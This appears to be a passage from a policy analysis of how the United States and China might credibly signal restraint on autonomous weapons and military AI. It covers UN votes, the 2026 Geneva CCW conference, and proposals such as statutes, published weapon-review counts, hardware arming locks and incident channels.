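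The joint statement is weak by the test of costly signals, because neither side gave anything up. It also has not visibly constrained the United States. In June 2026 the White House rescinded Biden's guidance on people's role in nuclear decisions, and the Chinese authors who had praised the joint statement did not publicly complain. The statement is still believable, but only because no government gains from letting software start a nuclear war by mistake.

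UN votes show how easily a government can reverse itself. In 2024, three countries voted against the General Assembly's resolution on lethal autonomous weapons and 15 abstained, and the United States was in neither group, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). In December 2025, the United States voted against resolution 80/57, which the Assembly adopted and which called on the CCW states to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

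| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons, 2025 (80/57) | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| AI in nuclear command and control, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Not among those against | Against |
| AI in the military domain, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against | Neither against nor abstaining | Against |

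Russia also voted against the 2024 resolution and China abstained on it, so both were consistent. The American change supports Patell and Guest's warning that a state's character is not fixed. It also weakens the idea that votes bind states to their positions, because Washington faced no obvious consequences for changing its own.

Biden and Xi endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Only a year later, the United States voted against a resolution that went further, demanding human control and oversight over entire nuclear command, control and communications systems. The resolution also opened with a reference to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, and Britain and France voted against it too. A foreign reader who saw only the vote count could easily conclude that Washington had gone back on its word.

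The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced declarations that are less demanding than a treaty would be. Even so, when 85 countries met for the third summit in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, only 35 signed the declaration. Neither the United States nor China did, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, repeated that weapons must always remain under human control and said that China would "maintain policy transparency".

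Geopolitechs also summarises an article by Jin Liang in Beijing Daily, a Communist Party newspaper, that gives an unusually direct Chinese reading of the American refusal. Jin thought Washington wanted to keep its technological lead, write rules only with like-minded allies and stay vague about autonomous weapons, while presenting itself as a "responsible user of AI". Zhu and Su had written something similar in 2023. Jin explained China's own refusal more kindly, saying the principles were vague and might lock in Western dominance, but also acknowledged that China is catching up and wants room to develop and deploy its own systems.

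Jin wrote that the United States refused to sign the declaration because it did not want binding rules, but also that both countries saw little value in the declaration because it was not binding. These claims conflict, because a government that wants to avoid binding rules should not mind signing a non-binding declaration. Jin's more persuasive explanation is that neither country can verify whether the other complies, so each fears that the other would sign and cheat.

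### The November 2026 conference in Geneva

In November 2026 the CCW's 128 member states came closer than before to negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons, but failed. They met in Geneva for a review conference that decides by consensus, so any member could block the outcome. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states as supporting or open to a binding instrument. Seven countries, including Austria and Panama, led the push for one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

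*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda. By Thursday evening the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the pro-treaty majority proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both phrases had been removed. The final text asks the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the states postponed deciding whether it will be binding.

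The Swiss ambassador who presided called the outcome a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. In a piece published by the Lieber Institute in April, Gerald Mako, a Western analyst of Russia, had correctly forecast that Moscow would oppose any binding instrument but accept non-binding recommendations or more talks among experts.

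A refusal to negotiate is weaker evidence of bad intentions than it looks. Some restrained governments would also refuse if they thought their rivals would sign a treaty and ignore it, as the American commission on AI argued in 2021. Suppose 60% of restrained governments and 90% of unrestrained ones would refuse. An analyst who initially saw a 30% chance that a government was restrained should then lower that estimate to about 22% if it refused.

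Løvold does not name China among the states that weakened the text. This is only weak evidence that China is willing to accept a treaty, because a government that disliked one could leave the objections to Russia and the United States. China would also give up little by supporting negotiations if they led to the narrow ban it has proposed.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Beijing in May 2026, Xi and Donald Trump agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. Xiao and colleagues call this a resumption, which implies that the first channel had lapsed. The Tsinghua account records an agreement to talk but no commitment about weapons.

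Sun advises the two sides to extend the principles they already share before moving to substantive military dialogue, for instance by asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the nuclear statement. This is easier to agree on, but it asks other countries to join a promise whose main weakness is that making it requires no sacrifice. Sun also suggests breaking nuclear systems down into separate steps and identifying the risk at each one. This would be more informative, because a government that names the steps from which it excludes AI gives its rival something specific to look for.

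### Promises by companies

Chinese military researchers have treated American companies as an arm of the American state. According to Patell and Guest, they consistently linked the abilities of DeepMind, the maker of AlphaGo, to "broader U.S. state power". Anyone who thinks this way might also treat a company's promise as a promise by the US government.

A supplier's limits restrain a military only if the military cannot buy the same thing elsewhere. Anthropic's break with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons in 2026 was a costly and convincing signal of the company's own position. But the Pentagon turned to other suppliers, so the break gave Chinese planners no reassurance about American weapons.

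### Proposals that could cost something

The proposals below differ mainly in how much an insincere government would lose by adopting them.

| Proposal | What a rival would learn | Cost to the state | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law instead of a directive | Whether the legislature will defend the limit | Less freedom to change the rules in wartime | Vague wording or secret exceptions |
| Published review counts | Whether reviewers ever reject a weapon | Embarrassment over waivers | Rivals can estimate how fast new weapons are coming |
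| Weapons built to need an operator's signal | Whether a drone can attack alone | The weapon fails when the enemy jams it | Rivals invest in jamming |
| Incident channel | Whether the other side reports accidents accurately | Admitting failures | A false report could delay a response |
| Shared testing methods | What the other side counts as reliable | Engineers' time | Clues to weaknesses; better weapons for the rival |
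| Expert dialogue | What the other side means by its terms | Very little | Participants may not know military plans |

A pledge may be more believable in a law than in a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite without asking anyone outside the executive branch. A statute gives members of Congress, including the president's opponents, a reason to object when the Pentagon breaks it. This partly answers Patell and Guest's doubt about voters, because a committee may defend its own law even if the public does not care what China was promised. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to set a "statutory floor" on human involvement, but its argument concerns American operational risk rather than foreign trust. It also considers the spread of modern AI through many military tasks more urgent than autonomy itself. A law confined to autonomous weapons would not cover targeting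 software that only advises people.

The Senate committee's draft law would constrain the US military only loosely, because it repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and a rival could seldom prove a breach of such a vague standard. A clearer rule would also be easier for foreigners to understand. Horowitz notes that even world leaders have wrongly cited a human-in-the-loop requirement as if it already existed. If Congress did enact one, it would restrict the armed forces far more than the present standard does, so it would be more convincing.

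China and Russia could pass similar laws, but an American reader would find them less convincing because neither country has an independent legislature or opposition press that could increase the consequences of breaking them.

The Pentagon could publish each year how many autonomous weapons entered the senior reviews, and how many were approved, rejected or exempted by waiver. A report of twelve submissions, nine approvals, two rejections and one waiver would show foreign readers that the reviews take place and sometimes stop a weapon. A report of no submissions would be as ambiguous as the current lack of published figures, because officials might be classing every weapon as semi-autonomous and therefore outside the reviews. The report would therefore also need to include the weapons that officials had judged to fall just outside the rules.

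An insincere government could invent the figures, though in the United States it would also have to mislead Congress, which has asked to be notified of waivers. China publishes no procedure for approving autonomous weapons, so a count from Beijing would mean little until it explained what it was counting. Going by Quek's results, figures that a government loses almost nothing by publishing may not persuade anyone, so the report's value would depend on whether it contained something embarrassing.

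Patell and Guest distinguish costly signals from what they call foreclosure guarantees, which make the forbidden act very difficult or impossible. For drones, such a guarantee might be a warhead that arms only on a coded signal from an operator, with the requirement built into the hardware so that a software update could not remove it. A rival could check this by examining an exported or captured drone.

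Both restrained and unrestrained militaries would strongly dislike this design, because its drones would be useless whenever the enemy jammed their radio links. The war in Ukraine has made jamming routine, and no government is likely to accept the handicap alone. Two rivals could accept it for a limited class of weapons, such as drones that patrol near each other's warships in peacetime. Each state would give up less there, and a mistaken attack would do the most political damage.

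**An incident channel.** Joining the channel that Qi proposes for clarifying AI incidents would prove little about restraint, since an aggressive government could find it just as useful. Using it would provide better evidence, because each time one side reported a minor malfunction, the other could compare the report with its own radar and radio records.

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a rival reports honestly at 30%. An honest rival always reports small incidents accurately, and a dishonest one does so 80% of the time because it sees little reason to lie about most of them. After five accurate reports, the analyst's estimate rises to about 57%. But a rival planning one important deception would report accurately until then, so its record would not help the analyst tell it from an honest one. The reports would still help the two navies avoid some accidents in the meantime.

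CSET cites the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis as a precedent. It also recommends that governments include costly signals in tabletop exercises and focused dialogues with competitors, so that officials learn how the other side interprets a given signal. This would reduce the risk of misread signals seen in RAND's wargame.

Qi suggests that China and the United States might eventually share some testing and validation practices, in limited and local ways. Without exchanging any results, they could compare how many trials a weapon must pass, how testers imitate jamming, and which errors count as unintended attacks. This would help officers judge whether a rival is careless. They would learn less about whether it is restrained, because a military that plans to field thousands of autonomous weapons needs good tests as much as one that plans to field a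 few.

Spending on testing would be easier for outsiders to see. CSET counts testing facilities among the sunk costs that states can use as signals. By that measure, the proposed cut to the Pentagon's operational testing office also sent a signal, though probably an unintended one.

**Expert dialogue.** Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019. Each side has published three reports on AI terms. The work is slow and inexpensive, and it cannot show that either government will keep a promise, but it can prevent a Chinese reader from mistaking "judgment" for "control", or an American reader from mistaking 智能化 for autonomous attack. Qi says such talks have had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example.

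Xiao proposes that the two sides define "red lines", sensitive areas where cooperation is not possible, and stop extending them. They could then share best practices on less sensitive matters. One advantage is that a government can later check whether the other side has moved its lines.

None of these measures has to pass the two-thirds threshold alone. Suppose restrained states are twice as likely as unrestrained ones to adopt each of three measures. If the measures are independent, an analyst who starts out 30% confident that a state is restrained reaches 63% after two of them and 77% after three. The measures are independent only if an insincere government would have to work separately to fake each one, as it would with a statute, a hardware requirement and a series of accurate incident reports, but not with three speeches.

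Signals can also cancel each other out, as CSET warns. In June 2026 a Senate committee voted to write the Pentagon's reviews into law, five days after the White House ordered a rewrite of the directive that requires them. A Chinese analyst could not tell from these two acts whether American limits were about to tighten or loosen.

### What openness gives away

The main objection to nearly all of these proposals is that a military that shows how it controls its weapons also shows how to defeat them. If the Pentagon revealed that a drone stops attacking after 20 minutes without contact, an enemy would jam it for longer than that. If China published the conditions in which its target recognition fails, American crews would try to recreate them. Jin listed the sensitivity of such secrets as one of the obstacles that kept both countries from signing in A Coruña, and CSET lists the conflict between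 transparency and security as one of the drawbacks of signalling.

Disclosure is a greater burden for a military that believes it is behind, because it has more weaknesses to hide and less reason to expect honesty to impress its rival. Chinese experts have written openly about unreliable AI and poor sensors, but Beijing has been closing off such sources since 2025. Li's promise of "policy transparency" covers what China says about its weapons but not how they work.

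Some information can reassure a rival without helping it much in an attack. For example, a government can publish the total number of weapons it has rejected, or a general rule on how many trials a drone must pass, without identifying any particular weapon. It can also release details of a weapon after retiring it. This is the safest kind of disclosure because it reveals little about present capabilities, but it is less convincing for the same reason. A rival worries about the weapons in service now, in a particular place, and above all about what their operators would do if the link failed.

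Governments took a larger risk when they agreed to limit missiles, but inspectors learned little from the INF Treaty's factory-gate checks beyond whether a missile was of a banned type. Nobody has yet devised a similar check for autonomous weapons that would let a foreign inspector see whether a drone waits for a person's approval without also revealing how it finds its targets.
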